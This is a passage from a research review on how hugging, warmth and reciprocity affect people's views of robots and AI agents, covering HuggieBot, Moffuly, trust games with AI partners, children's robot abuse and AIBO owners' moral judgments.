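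Differences between the studies may explain why these findings don't match those of the PR2 experiment. The PR2's "cold" outfit was an unheated fleece, which doesn't feel cold the way a cold hand does. People watching a horror film may also want comfort more than people taking part in a series of test hugs. And each of Park and Lee's participants met the robot at a single temperature, whereas the PR2's huggers tried all three bodies and knew that the same machine was underneath, so they had good reason not to think it had become more caring just because its covering had changed.

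The usual explanation for an effect of temperature starts with babies, who repeatedly feel a parent's body heat and affection at the same time. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson suggest that this leaves a lasting association between the two, which would explain why we call kind people warm. If so, physical warmth could bring affection to mind even when it comes from a heating pad, and people might then attribute that affection to the person or robot in front of them.

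The best-known evidence for this comes from two experiments that Lawrence Williams and John Bargh published in 2008. In one, people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to be warmer, meaning more generous and caring, than people who had held iced coffee did. In the other, people who had held a hot pack were more likely than those who had held a cold one to choose a reward for a friend instead of for themselves.

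Neither result has held up well. In 2014, Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the experiment with the packs in three laboratories, with 861 people in total, and found no effect in any laboratory. Block and Kuchenbecker knew about this failed replication when they planned their robot's heated outfit, but they believed that the coffee result was sound. Christopher Chabris and colleagues then repeated both experiments with more than three times as many people as the originals and found effects close to zero. The evidence on touch technology is also mixed. Willemse, Heylen and van Erp reported in 2018 that communicating through warm devices that convey touch did not increase social warmth.

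The failed replications weaken the explanation more than they weaken the robot experiments. In the coffee experiment, people held a warm cup and judged another person, so any effect had to come from a loose association between heat and kindness. A robot's warm skin is part of what people are judging. They could prefer a warm robot because it feels more like an animal or is nicer to hold, without any such association left over from infancy. An experimenter could test this by having people hold a warm cup while they meet an unheated robot. If the association explains the preference, the cup should work about as well as warm skin.

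### Letting go too early

The length of the PR2's hugs had a much clearer effect on its social ratings. In the shortest hug, the robot let go one second after closing its arms. In another, it let go when the person pressed a sensor on its back, much as people pat each other's backs to end a hug, and in the longest, it let go five seconds after the press. People rated the robot as less social and more selfish when it let go early than when it let go on cue or held on too long. Setting aside stable differences between people, hug length accounted for roughly 36% of the remaining variation in how social the robot seemed and 40% in how caring.

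The same thirty people gave these ratings in the session in which they had tried the three bodies. They were evidently willing to change their minds about how social the robot was because of what it did, but not because of what it wore. This makes sense if they were judging the robot's attitude towards them, since a person who breaks off a hug after a second seems reluctant, but wearing a thin coat doesn't make someone seem that way.

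People did not rate the robot that held on for five extra seconds as significantly less social or caring than the robot that let go on cue. They did notice that it was slow to respond to a clear signal: twenty-six of the thirty asked whether it was working or remarked that it wasn't letting go. Block, summarizing her research in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *How does HuggieBot compare to a human hugging partner?*, says that people dislike being held too long as much as being released too soon. This fits the comments but not the ratings. People may have taken the long hug for a technical fault, or for enthusiasm.

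Block and Kuchenbecker also report that people prefer to be squeezed. They base this on comments from participants, including three who told the experimenter that they liked a good, tight hug. But tightness made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. Block and Kuchenbecker suspect that their settings were too similar, because they had kept the tightest one gentle for safety.

That may be right about the upper end of the range, but in the loosest setting the robot's arms did not touch the person. People put their arms around the robot and got what the researchers call an "air hug", yet they did not rate it as significantly less social or caring than when it held them. This is surprising if people judge a robot by whether it hugs back. They may have counted the gesture as a returned hug, since the robot had asked for the hug and put its arms around them without touching them.

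After twelve hugs, people saw the robot as more of a social agent than they had beforehand, trusted it more and felt more understood by it. There was no comparison group that spent the same time with the robot without hugging it, so familiarity could explain some of the change. Ten people still said they preferred human hugs, because the robot didn't understand why they wanted a hug and wouldn't react properly, for example by squeezing harder when they did. They were complaining about a lack of reciprocity, but they blamed it on the robot's lack of understanding.

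### Robots that adjust and respond

The PR2 was a poor hugger partly because it was huge and an experimenter had to fit its arms to each person by hand. In *The Six Hug Commandments*, Block, Christen and colleagues (2021) replaced it with HuggieBot 2.0, which had slimmer arms and a heated, inflatable chest under a robe and sweatshirt. Thirty-two people, mostly without a technical background, each hugged it eight times, once for every combination of three abilities turned on or off: starting a hug on seeing someone approach, fitting its arms to the person's body, and letting go when the person wanted to stop.

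Fitting the robot's arms to the person made the biggest difference. The arms closed until sensors in the joints registered enough resistance, instead of stopping at a fixed position. People found the robot much friendlier when it did this (F(1,31) = 84.925, p < .001), and more natural, more enjoyable to hug and more socially intelligent.

When the robot adjusts its hug to a person's size, it also puts more of their body against its heated chest. People praised the warmth in 100 of the 256 questionnaires, most often after hugs in which the robot had adjusted. The chest was heated in all eight hugs, so the experiment can't show how much of the added friendliness came from the robot responding to the person and how much from the extra pressure and heat.

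Letting go on cue, by contrast, did not significantly improve any rating. This fits poorly with the earlier finding about short hugs, because when HuggieBot 2.0 ignored the person's cues, it let go one second after closing its arms, just as the PR2 had. Block and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold this time, but the PR2 result would easily have passed it. They also asked about friendliness and social intelligence instead of how social and caring the robot was. Still, 17 of the 32 people said they preferred hugs that ended on cue, and some complained when the robot let go early that "he didn't want to hug me!" There is decent evidence, then, that people notice an early release and sometimes take it as rejection, but the evidence that they think less of the robot for it is mixed.

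*In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) next examined how a robot should respond during a hug. In the study, 32 people held, rubbed, patted or squeezed HuggieBot 2.0 while an experimenter chose its responses. People rated squeezes highest, whatever they had just done to the robot. This suggests that people don't need a robot to copy their gestures. But they also valued variety, and liked it when the robot made a gesture unprompted.

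The researchers used these ratings to program HuggieBot 3.0, which could recognise the four gestures and respond without an operator. Sixteen new participants felt more understood by the robot after the experiment than before it. Feeling understood is close to what we want from a confidant, so this is some of the better evidence that a responsive hug affects social standing. But the same rating had also risen after hugs from the PR2, which couldn't respond to a squeeze. So some of the increase may come from getting used to hugging a robot, whether or not it responds.

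Roboticists often ask about the quality of a robot's hug but not about the robot's social standing. Drolet, Campbell and Ben Amor (2022), in *Learning and Blending Robot Hugging Behaviors in Time and Space*, developed a robot dressed as a plush bear that could change its movements if the person switched arms partway through a hug. The 22 people who tried it rated its timing, its responsiveness and how well it matched their type of hug. People could rate a robot highly on all three without seeing it as a social being.

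### A robot that hugs back

The PR2 and HuggieBot experiments have no condition in which the robot is hugged but doesn't hug back. *Robot reciprocation of hugs increases both interacting times and self-disclosures* (Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues, 2020) included one. Its robot, Moffuly, is a two-metre teddy bear that introduces itself to participants. A hidden operator chose what it said, but all the participants believed it was autonomous.

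Shiomi and colleagues divided 48 people into three equal groups. One group only talked with Moffuly, a robot bear, another hugged it without being hugged back, and in the third Moffuly returned the hug and patted people as they talked. Everyone had to stay for ten minutes and could then stay for up to ten more. The people Moffuly hugged back stayed longer than either of the other groups (F(2,45) = 18.030, p < .001), and a larger share of their conversation was about personal matters such as hobbies and experiences (F(2,45) = 8.162, p = .001). The other two groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

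So reciprocated touch had an effect here that touch alone did not. Confiding in a robot is also a more direct sign of its social standing than describing it as "social" on a questionnaire. But Moffuly timed many of its pats to when the person finished saying something, which could have encouraged people to keep talking, as a nod does. Some people may also have stayed for the hug itself. One man asked the robot to open its arms, turned his back to it, closed his eyes and stayed like that in silence until the session ended. He was certainly enjoying the hug, but it's hard to say whether he was treating Moffuly as company or as a comfortable object.

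The three groups did not differ significantly in how good they said Moffuly was overall (p = .193). If people were consciously marking an unresponsive robot down, we might expect them to rate it lower. Researchers who rely only on questionnaires could therefore miss an effect of reciprocity on how people behave.

The team had found a similar result in an earlier experiment with Moffuly, in which 36 people hugged the robot and it hugged half of them back. At the end, Moffuly mentioned that it was collecting donations for earthquake victims. People it had hugged gave more on average (t(34) = 2.391, p = .022), though they weren't significantly more likely to give at all: 11 of 18 donated, against 8 of 18 in the other group. The sums were small, averaging less than 140 yen. Overall impressions of the robot were again about the same in both groups.

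### Hugging a robot instead of a person

A robot's hug might comfort someone even if it falls short of a person's. Block and her colleagues tested this with HuggieBot 4.0, which answers every gesture with a squeeze. They put people through a stressful task and then gave them ten minutes to recover. Some hugged a friendly woman they didn't know, some a woman who behaved robotically, and some the robot in its active or passive mode, while others got no hug. The researchers tracked heart rate and used saliva samples to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, and oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Block concluded that hugging the robot was "somewhat comparable to hugging a person".

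That comparison was with a stranger, so the standard was fairly low. Block told heise online that HuggieBot doesn't feel like a good friend or a partner, and likened it to a friendly stranger. That is a modest social standing, and most of us would accept a hug from a friendly stranger only in special circumstances.

Bodily responses are also poor evidence of what people think about a robot. In an experiment described in the University of Amsterdam's *Breathing robots reveal how fear spreads through touch* (2025), more than 100 students hugged a furry robot while watching a scary film clip. The robot's motorised ribcage stayed still or moved as if it were breathing calmly or hyperventilating. Heart rates rose most among students holding the hyperventilating robot. They may have felt they were holding something frightened, but rapid movement against the chest could also raise heart rate without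 any such thought.

### Touch and moral standing

None of these results concerns whether a robot can be wronged. The closest item in the HuggieBot questionnaires was whether people were afraid of breaking something while using the robot. That is a fear of causing damage, and it did not change significantly over the twelve hugs in the PR2 experiment.

The donations to earthquake victims measure moral behaviour towards humans. Someone can be more generous after a pleasant hug without thinking that they owe the robot anything. The ethical concern that Moffuly's makers raise is also about people. They worry that a robot could form a bond with someone by hugging them, then exploit that bond to extract money.

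Researchers could fill this gap without building a new robot. They could randomly assign people to a robot that hugs back or one that doesn't, have an experimenter shut the robot in a closet despite its protests, as in the Robovie study, and ask participants whether that was all right and why. If those who had been hugged objected more often, touch would have affected the robot's moral standing. Softness and heat are worth testing the same way. Changing them made little difference to how caring the PR2 seemed, but people might still be more reluctant to shut away a soft, warm robot.

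## Do people treat a robot worse when it cannot give and take?

Returning a hug is only one kind of reciprocity. If people feel they owe nothing to a thing that gives nothing back, we would expect them to treat unresponsive robots worse than responsive ones. A comparison of a robot dog with a stuffed dog seems at first to support this.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, had 80 children between about three and six years old play with Sony's robot dog AIBO and with a plush dog of roughly the same size. They coded 2,360 acts from film of the sessions. They counted an act as an attempt at reciprocity if the child did something to a dog and expected it to respond in kind, as when one child put a ball in front of AIBO and told it to kick. The children made 683 such attempts with AIBO and 180 with the plush dog.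 The children mistreated AIBO 39 times, for instance by hitting, squashing or throwing it, and the plush dog 184 times.

AIBO's responsiveness could explain the difference in mistreatment, but so could other differences between it and the stuffed dog. A plush dog is easy to throw, and throwing it does little harm. AIBO was hard and moved without warning, and children startled or backed away from it 143 times, compared with once for the stuffed dog. A child who is a little afraid of a robot is unlikely to swing it around. The children also moved the stuffed dog or gave it a voice 207 times, but did so with AIBO only 20 times, and a toy that children have to move by hand will probably get rougher handling. To isolate reciprocity, researchers would need to compare two AIBOs that move equally often, only one of which responds to the child.

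The children were just as affectionate with the stuffed dog, which couldn't respond, as with AIBO. They petted, hugged, kissed or otherwise showed affection to the stuffed dog 310 times and to AIBO 294 times. The interviewer also asked half of them about friendship and moral standing, including whether it was OK to hit each dog or leave it alone for a week. Although the children threw the stuffed dog around more, they were, if anything, slightly more likely to grant it moral standing. Averaged over the moral questions, 67% of the children granted moral standing to the stuffed dog and 63% to AIBO.

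Treating something badly, thinking it is all right to do so, and thinking it can't be wronged are three different things. A preschooler may throw a toy dog and then say that nobody should hit it. Poker players think it is fine to bluff a friend out of his money, but they know the friend can be wronged. Counts of thrown toys, or of money kept in a game, measure only how people treat something.

Other studies of children show the same split between behaviour and judgment. Shen describes how toddlers who spent five months with QRIO, a small humanoid robot, hugged it and looked after it, but played roughly with a toy robot. This comparison has the same problem as the one with the stuffed dog, since QRIO and the toy differed in many ways. Melson and colleagues had 72 children aged 7 to 15 meet both AIBO and a live Australian Shepherd. The children spent more time touching the live dog and staying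 close to it. But according to the British Psychological Society, they were no more likely to say it was okay to hit AIBO than a real dog. Perhaps hardly any of them would have approved of hitting either, and if so, the question could not have revealed a small difference in standing.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

In economic games, researchers can control what a machine gives and measure what people give back. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which people played a game once, for real money, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. The agent had no body, and the researchers programmed it to cooperate as often as people did.

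In the study's version of the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player who betrayed that trust earned 60 cents more than by sharing, and the first player got 60 cents less than by ending the game at once.

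Of the second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared the points with a human (55 of 73) but only 34% with an AI agent (26 of 77). Before they learned what their partner had done, 79% predicted that a human would cooperate and 83% that an AI would, so most had not expected the AI to be selfish. First players also trusted the AI about as often as humans (78% against 74%).

Most people kept the money even though the AI had already done its part, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people treat machines badly because machines don't reciprocate. They didn't seem to be trying to beat the machine either. In another game, the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. In that game, people cooperated about as often with an AI (80%) as with a human (86%).

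However, the AI could not fully reciprocate, because it could give people money but had no use for any money they gave back. People may have kept the points because they thought there was nobody to repay. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this by telling some later participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution is impersonal, and people might be more generous if they knew that a particular person would get the money.

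Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people cooperate with each other because each side gives up something for the benefit of both. If people think a machine is only pursuing the goal it was given, they may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice they should return. On this view, a lack of reciprocity does matter, but it lies in the machine's motive, however well the machine behaves. Karpus and colleagues did not test this explanation.

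They did design a game that makes the partner's kindness harder to deny. In this Reciprocity game, played by 326 people, the second player can take a risk for the first player's sake with no chance of earning extra. The first player then either splits the final $2 equally or keeps all of it. Of the people who reached this choice, 43% split the money with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI (p = .0003).

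### Guilt in Japan and the United States

People exploit machines more in some countries than in others. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play two of the games, the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100.

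| Game and country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The gaps are statistically significant in the United States but not in Japan. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed in Japan, so people there may still favour humans. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game (p = .006).

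Both groups also rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after learning the outcome. Among people who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, whereas people in Japan reported similar guilt for exploiting either partner. The American scores may understate the difference between humans and machines, because the people who would have felt worst about cheating a human had presumably shared the money and so weren't in the comparison.

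The AI was the same in both countries and could not benefit from money in either. That inability can't by itself explain why Americans exploited it so freely, so people must also differ in how they view it. Karpus and colleagues speculate that people in Japan may be more likely to see robots as moral patients, and they cite a survey in which Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. But they also mention that people in Japan may care more about their reputation, or may be quicker to imagine a human who stands to gain from the AI's winnings. A person could feel guilty for either of those reasons without thinking they had wronged the AI.

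Low guilt is similarly ambiguous. An American who felt nothing after taking the AI's points may have thought that the AI couldn't be wronged, or that taking points wrongs nobody when the rules of the game allow it. The second explanation is less plausible, since Americans felt some guilt towards humans under the same rules.

### Machines that people expect to be selfish

People sometimes treat a machine worse because they expect it not to reciprocate. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment with five games in which people cooperated and trusted less when they knew that ChatGPT had made the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and tried to protect themselves. This contradicts Karpus and colleagues' finding that people expect machines to cooperate as much as humans do. One reason could be that people had formed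 opinions about ChatGPT before they played.

But self-protection is weak evidence about moral standing. Someone who won't lend money to a stranger for fear of not being repaid still thinks it would be wrong to rob him.

A machine does not get better treatment just by giving more. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They knew whether each partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated about as much with "fair" agents as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that nearly always cooperated.

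This result suggests that people reciprocate more readily with a machine that seems to expect fair treatment than with one that is generous no matter what they do. The agents could not punish anyone in a later round, because the partner changed every time, so their messages may have made the difference. People may have felt bound by a fair agreement, or may have enjoyed dealing with a partner that talked like a reasonable person. In either case, they need not have thought that breaking the deal would wrong the agent.

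Karpus and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that algorithms can learn to get people to cooperate in repeated games, but that the cooperation collapses once people know they are playing with a machine. They also describe a talking robot that cooperated with humans more efficiently than humans did with each other. People still cooperated less with the robot than with other people, even though it was clearly able to reciprocate.

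### Helping a robot that gives nothing back

In most of these games, the machine gives first and the researchers watch what people do in return. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) instead examines how people see a robot after they have done something for it. The 129 participants, whose median age was 20, read a story in Japanese rather than meeting a robot. In the story, a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down. The reader repaired it in one version and only moved it to the next room in another. In two further versions, the relative repaired or moved it while the reader watched.

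People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it (F(1,124) = 8.54, p = .004). They also granted it more moral rights (p = .039) and were more reluctant to throw it away (p = .031). Watching the relative repair it had no significant effect on any of these judgments. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that we think of a good deed as having someone who does it and someone who benefits, so people who see themselves as doing one may imagine that the robot can enjoy the result.

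If this is right, a robot can gain moral standing without giving anything back, because the person's own kindness is enough. Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve the robot's mind, is that people dislike throwing away things they have worked on, as they might with a chair they had mended. That would explain why repairing HK-12 made people more reluctant to discard it but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat, and why watching somebody else repair it made no difference.

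This explanation works less well for the ratings of pleasure, since few people think a mended chair feels pleasure. Perceived pleasure statistically accounted for the effect of helping on both moral rights and reluctance to discard the robot. But people answered all these questions at about the same time, after reading the same story, so they may have felt protective of the robot first and credited it with pleasure as a result.

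The evidence that the effect is specific to helping the robot oneself is also mixed. The difference between doing the repair and watching it was clear for reluctance to throw HK-12 away (p = .010) but fell short of the usual significance threshold for moral rights (p = .071).

### Fair shares and credit

Children are less bothered by an unequal share if a robot gets less. Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023), in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, told 273 children aged 4 to 9 about someone who had one item left over and gave it to one child instead of throwing it in the trash. The recipient left with less was a second child in one version of the story and a robot in the other.

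In this task, the other recipient would not have got the item in either case, so giving it to the child did that recipient no material harm. Any objection to the unequal split therefore has to rest on fairness, and it doesn't matter whether a robot has any use for the item. In both experiments, the children still judged the split to be fairer when a robot got less. In the second, where they saw a video of the robot's mechanical movements, they also expected the robot to be less angry than a child would be. The older children distinguished between robots and children more sharply than the younger ones did.

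These judgments are about whether the treatment is fair, so they are closer to moral standing than how much money people keep in a game. They also fit the view that children think about a robot's feelings, since a robot that doesn't mind getting less seems to have less to complain about. The robot's ability to give something back played no part in the story. By contrast, most of the children who met Robovie agreed that cutting off its turn was unfair, but Robovie had just played with them and complained about losing its turn. The robot in Ayalon and colleagues' experiments had done neither, so we can't tell whether the complaint or the shared game made the difference.

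Adults gave a robot credit for what it contributed in all four studies in Gary's (2014) *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*. Gary had 24 adults work with the robot, Robovie, on a collaborative task for about half an hour, and showed videos of such a session to several hundred others. She asked, among other things, whose name should appear on an award for the finished design.

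In one study, 80 adults watched the same kind of video, but Gary told half of them that someone was controlling the robot remotely. That half gave Robovie less credit because they attributed less of a mind to it. So the reciprocity that earns a robot credit seems to depend on whether people believe the ideas are its own, even when it contributes just as much to the design.

Gary's last study separates being treated unfairly from feeling it. She interviewed 48 adults after they watched a video, and they tended to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. These two views are compatible, because a person can be wronged without feeling it, as when someone secretly reads a friend's diary. Participants were more likely to accept that Robovie could be in an unfair situation if they believed that it acted by itself.

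This is some of the better evidence that people can think a robot has been wronged without thinking that it feels anything. But people who call it "unfair" to leave a contributor off an award may not mean that the contributor was wronged. The omission also makes the award inaccurate, and some people might object only because they want the record to be correct. Everyone in these studies also saw a Robovie that had contributed something. To find out whether giving earns a robot moral standing, researchers would also have to ask about a Robovie that contributed nothing.

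### Children who abuse robots in public

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes do much worse to robots than keep a few points for themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* mentions hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot from Canada that travelled thousands of miles with help from strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it. Children sometimes block other robots' paths, insult them, or kick and punch them.

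In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) traced how nine children went from first approaching a robot to seriously abusing it. They then analysed recordings of 522 children who came near the robot and 363 who physically abused it. Children were more likely to approach the robot if other children were already there, and more likely to abuse it if they saw another child doing so. They were also more likely to become violent if others joined in or encouraged them. All five influences the researchers tested came from other people. Nobody seems to have compared how children in public treat a responsive robot and an unresponsive one.

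People might even treat a responsive robot worse. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, report that children most often say they abuse robots out of curiosity, enjoyment or peer pressure. Some people step in front of a moving robot to see how it reacts, and a robot that never reacted would soon bore them. Earlier attempts to stop the abuse had robots appeal to pity or speak politely, but these do not seem to have worked well.

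Nishiwaki and colleagues therefore tested whether it helps if the robot gets angry, which is a way of responding in kind to bad treatment. Twenty-three children aged 7 to 9 each spent four breaks from arithmetic with a Robovie robot patrolling a room. The researchers changed its hat and name tag each time so it would seem like a different robot. In one break it calmly asked the child to move, and in the other three it became furious, quietly angry or scolding if the child kept blocking it. An adult working with the researchers showed the child how to block the robot, then sat in a corner.

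The children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times (p = .011). The other two kinds of anger made no significant difference, and no kind of anger significantly reduced the total time children spent in the robot's way. Fourteen of the 23 children described the calm robot as kind or polite, and nine called the furious one scary. The calm robot's apparent warmth evidently did not protect it. The children probably gave the furious robot more room because it frightened them, not because they thought they owed it more.

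Fifteen of the children said that at least some of the robots looked troubled, so the children weren't blocking the robots in the belief that they didn't mind. The researchers did not ask the children whether it was all right to block a robot that looked troubled. The children had some reason to think it was, since an adult had shown them how to block the robots and told them they could do what they wanted during their break.

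## Do people who see a robot as a companion also grant it moral standing?

The people in those games and corridors had not met the machines before. A companion is someone whose company a person values over time, and few experiments last long enough for such a bond to form. Researchers have therefore either described a robot as a companion and asked people how they would treat it, or studied people who already had one at home.

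### Robots described as companions

Wang and Krumhuber asked their question about four robots and an electromagnetic shock in the last of four studies. In the first three, they asked whether people think a robot feels more if its purpose is to keep people company.

In the first study, 151 people in London cafés and public libraries read short descriptions of four robots. One group read that the robots could do commercial work, such as helping customers in a shop. Another read that they could do social work, such as keeping lonely people company, and a third read nothing about their jobs. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the social robots' capacity for emotion 12.4 points higher than the commercial robots' (p = .001) and 14.3 points higher than the capacity of robots with no stated job (p < .001). Ratings of how well the robots could think and control themselves hardly differed.

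The social descriptions also mentioned things the robots could do, such as holding conversations, and people may have inferred emotion from those abilities. In a second study with 50 people, Wang and Krumhuber left out the job details and wrote only that analysts expected a robot to have either great economic value or great social value, which they defined as social support and companionship. The robot with social value still scored 10.2 points higher on emotion than the one with economic value (p = .010).

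Next, 172 people online saw pictures of three robots' heads and shoulders. The first picture had no description. The other two came with a forecast of high or low value, which was social for half the participants and economic for the rest. People attributed more emotion to the robot with high social value than to the undescribed robot (by 12.2 points, p < .001) or the robot with low social value (by 10.0 points, p < .001). The robot with low social value scored about two points higher than the undescribed one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .313).

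People saw more emotion in a robot when it was predicted to be a good companion, but they didn't see less when it was predicted to be a poor one. This is some evidence against the idea that robots lose standing because people find them poor companions. If people thought less of a robot's feelings because it lacked companionship, they should have seen the least emotion in the robot with low social value.

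One explanation is that people assume robots are poor company unless told otherwise, so they learned nothing new from the bad forecast. Wang and Krumhuber had expected this. Another is that people rated the robots' ability to feel emotion well below their ability to think, which left less room for the emotion ratings to fall.

The forecasts about profit had the opposite effect. A forecast of low economic value lowered a robot's perceived ability to think by 8.8 points compared with no description (p = .004), while a forecast of high value did not raise it. People presumably expect robots to be useful, so they rate one lower if it isn't. If disappointment lowers the ratings, someone who expects company from a robot might still rate it lower for not providing any. A child who has just played I Spy with a talking robot expects more from it than an adult looking at a photograph does.

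### Four robots and one shock

In the last study, people rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot to the shock. Lower scores mean more protection.

| Kind of value | High value | Low value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social (support and companionship) | 2.95 | 5.56 | 2.61 |
| Economic (profit) | 3.60 | 5.45 | 1.85 |

People were much readier to sacrifice a robot that promised little companionship than one that promised a lot, so a lack of companionship seemed to count against a robot here. But they were almost as ready to sacrifice unprofitable robots. The gap between high and low value was 2.61 points for companionship and 1.85 for profit, so about 70% of the apparent effect of companionship also appears for profit, which is unrelated to being good company.

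Perceived suffering can't explain that part of the effect. Participants expected the robot with low social value to feel about as little pain and sadness as the profitable robot, yet they were two points more willing to sacrifice the robot with low social value. Usefulness is a simpler explanation. It could also explain some of the extra protection the companion robot got, because destroying that robot would also hurt the lonely people it was going to help. Protecting the robot for their sake would be what Banks calls indirect consideration.

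The task also forced people to compare the robots, so someone who gave the useless ones a high score may have had nothing against them and only preferred losing them to losing the others. Because the study didn't include a robot without a description, we can't tell whether telling people a robot would be poor company made them protect it less or telling them it would be good company made them protect it more.

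Wang and Krumhuber nevertheless conclude that social value earned the robot rights as a moral patient. They cite a correlation of −.331 between how much people expected a robot to suffer and how willing they were to sacrifice it. But expected suffering accounts for only about 11% (−.331 squared) of the variation in willingness to sacrifice a robot.

Even that 11% is hard to interpret. Wang and Krumhuber pooled 440 pairs of ratings, four from each person, so the correlation mixes differences between people with differences between robots. The companion robot had the highest suffering scores and the lowest sacrifice scores. That alone would produce a negative correlation, even if the robot's description had affected the two judgments separately. It would have been more informative to check, for the companion robot alone, whether the people who expected it to suffer most were also the most reluctant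 to sacrifice it.

### AIBO's owners

Unlike the participants in these studies, AIBO's owners had lived with the robot they were judging. In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 postings from three online forums about Sony's robot dog. Of the people who wrote them, 75% described AIBO as a technology, 60% credited it with mental states and 59% treated it as a social being, but only 12% granted it moral standing.

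Kahn and colleagues quote one member who loved an AIBO called Spaz, told him so all the time, and thought of him as a companion and part of the family. The same member remembered buying Spaz out of fascination with the technology. Evidently an owner could enjoy AIBO's company without forgetting that it was a machine.

Even if everyone in the 12% also saw AIBO as a social being, that leaves 47% who described a social relationship with it but never wrote anything that gave it moral standing, or about four in five of those who described such a relationship. Taken at face value, this means most people who find a robot good company don't think anyone can wrong it.

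But nobody had asked the members whether AIBO could be wronged. Someone who plays with an AIBO every evening will mention affection for it in passing, but has little reason to say that hitting it would be wrong. *What is a human?* (Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007) reports how two members reacted when somebody threw an AIBO into the garbage on a live-action TV programme. One called this "so awful and mean", and the other compared it to putting puppies in a bag and burying them. If they had missed the programme, they might never have written anything to suggest that AIBO could be wronged.

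The researchers' moral category also combined claims that AIBO had rights, deserved respect or could receive care with claims that it could be responsible or blameworthy. An owner who blames AIBO for knocking over a vase is treating it as a wrongdoer rather than as a possible victim, so fewer than 12% of people may have thought that AIBO could be wronged. In 2004, The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reported that under 10% of owners thought that AIBO had rights or could be blamed. But the social and moral categories seem hard to separate in places. The member who loved Spaz wrote of caring about him as a pal, which Kahn and colleagues present as an example of friendship, though it could also be a sign of moral concern.

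A few owners did feel they owed their robot something because of the relationship. One, who was working away from home more and more and no longer had time to play with AIBO, wrote that "he deserves more than that". This is a complaint about a lack of companionship, but the owner is the one failing to provide it.

The Christian Science Monitor describes another owner, Boutchia, who felt guilty about selling an AIBO called Lila and decided to keep her. Boutchia said that "intellectually" you realise these robots have no feelings, but you become protective of them over time. She also felt guilty about playing with her two newer robot dogs. Her guilt seems to have come from her history with Lila, not from a belief that Lila could suffer. It's less clear that she thought selling Lila would wrong the robot, since people can feel guilty about selling their grandmother's piano without thinking they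 have wronged it.

### Why children seem more generous than owners

When Melson, Kahn and colleagues compared AIBO with a live dog, 76% of children granted AIBO moral standing and 86% granted it to the dog. The figure for AIBO is six times the figure for adults who had lived with one. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured moral standing, since it would be strange if children who had just met AIBO cared about it so much more often than its owners did.

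The children had to answer direct questions, and a "not OK" counted as granting AIBO moral standing even if the child was thinking only of the waste or of how bad violence is for the person who commits it, a reason Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues mention. The interview therefore counted some children who objected for reasons unrelated to AIBO's moral standing, and the forum study missed people who would have objected if asked. The interview's 76% is probably too high and the forum study's 12% too low. After all, the same team's preschoolers gave a stuffed dog about as much moral standing as AIBO when an interviewer asked about both.

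Hardly any child thinks that a dog can't be wronged, so the live dog's figure of 86% presumably falls short of 100% because of misunderstandings, or exceptions such as a dog that bites. Children can also give the same answer for different reasons. They object to destroying a live dog because that would kill it, but they may object to destroying AIBO because that would be wasteful. The ten-point gap between the dog and AIBO may therefore understate how differently the children saw them.

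Owners and children also differed in age and in how long they had known AIBO, so comparing them can't show how living with a robot affects people's moral views. That would require asking the same questions of owners and of similar people who have never had a robot. In the children's study, AIBO scored lower than the live dog on mental states and sociality as well as on moral standing, so it is unclear whether the children granted it less moral standing because it was worse company or because it seemed to have less of a mind.

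### Telling children what a robot lacks

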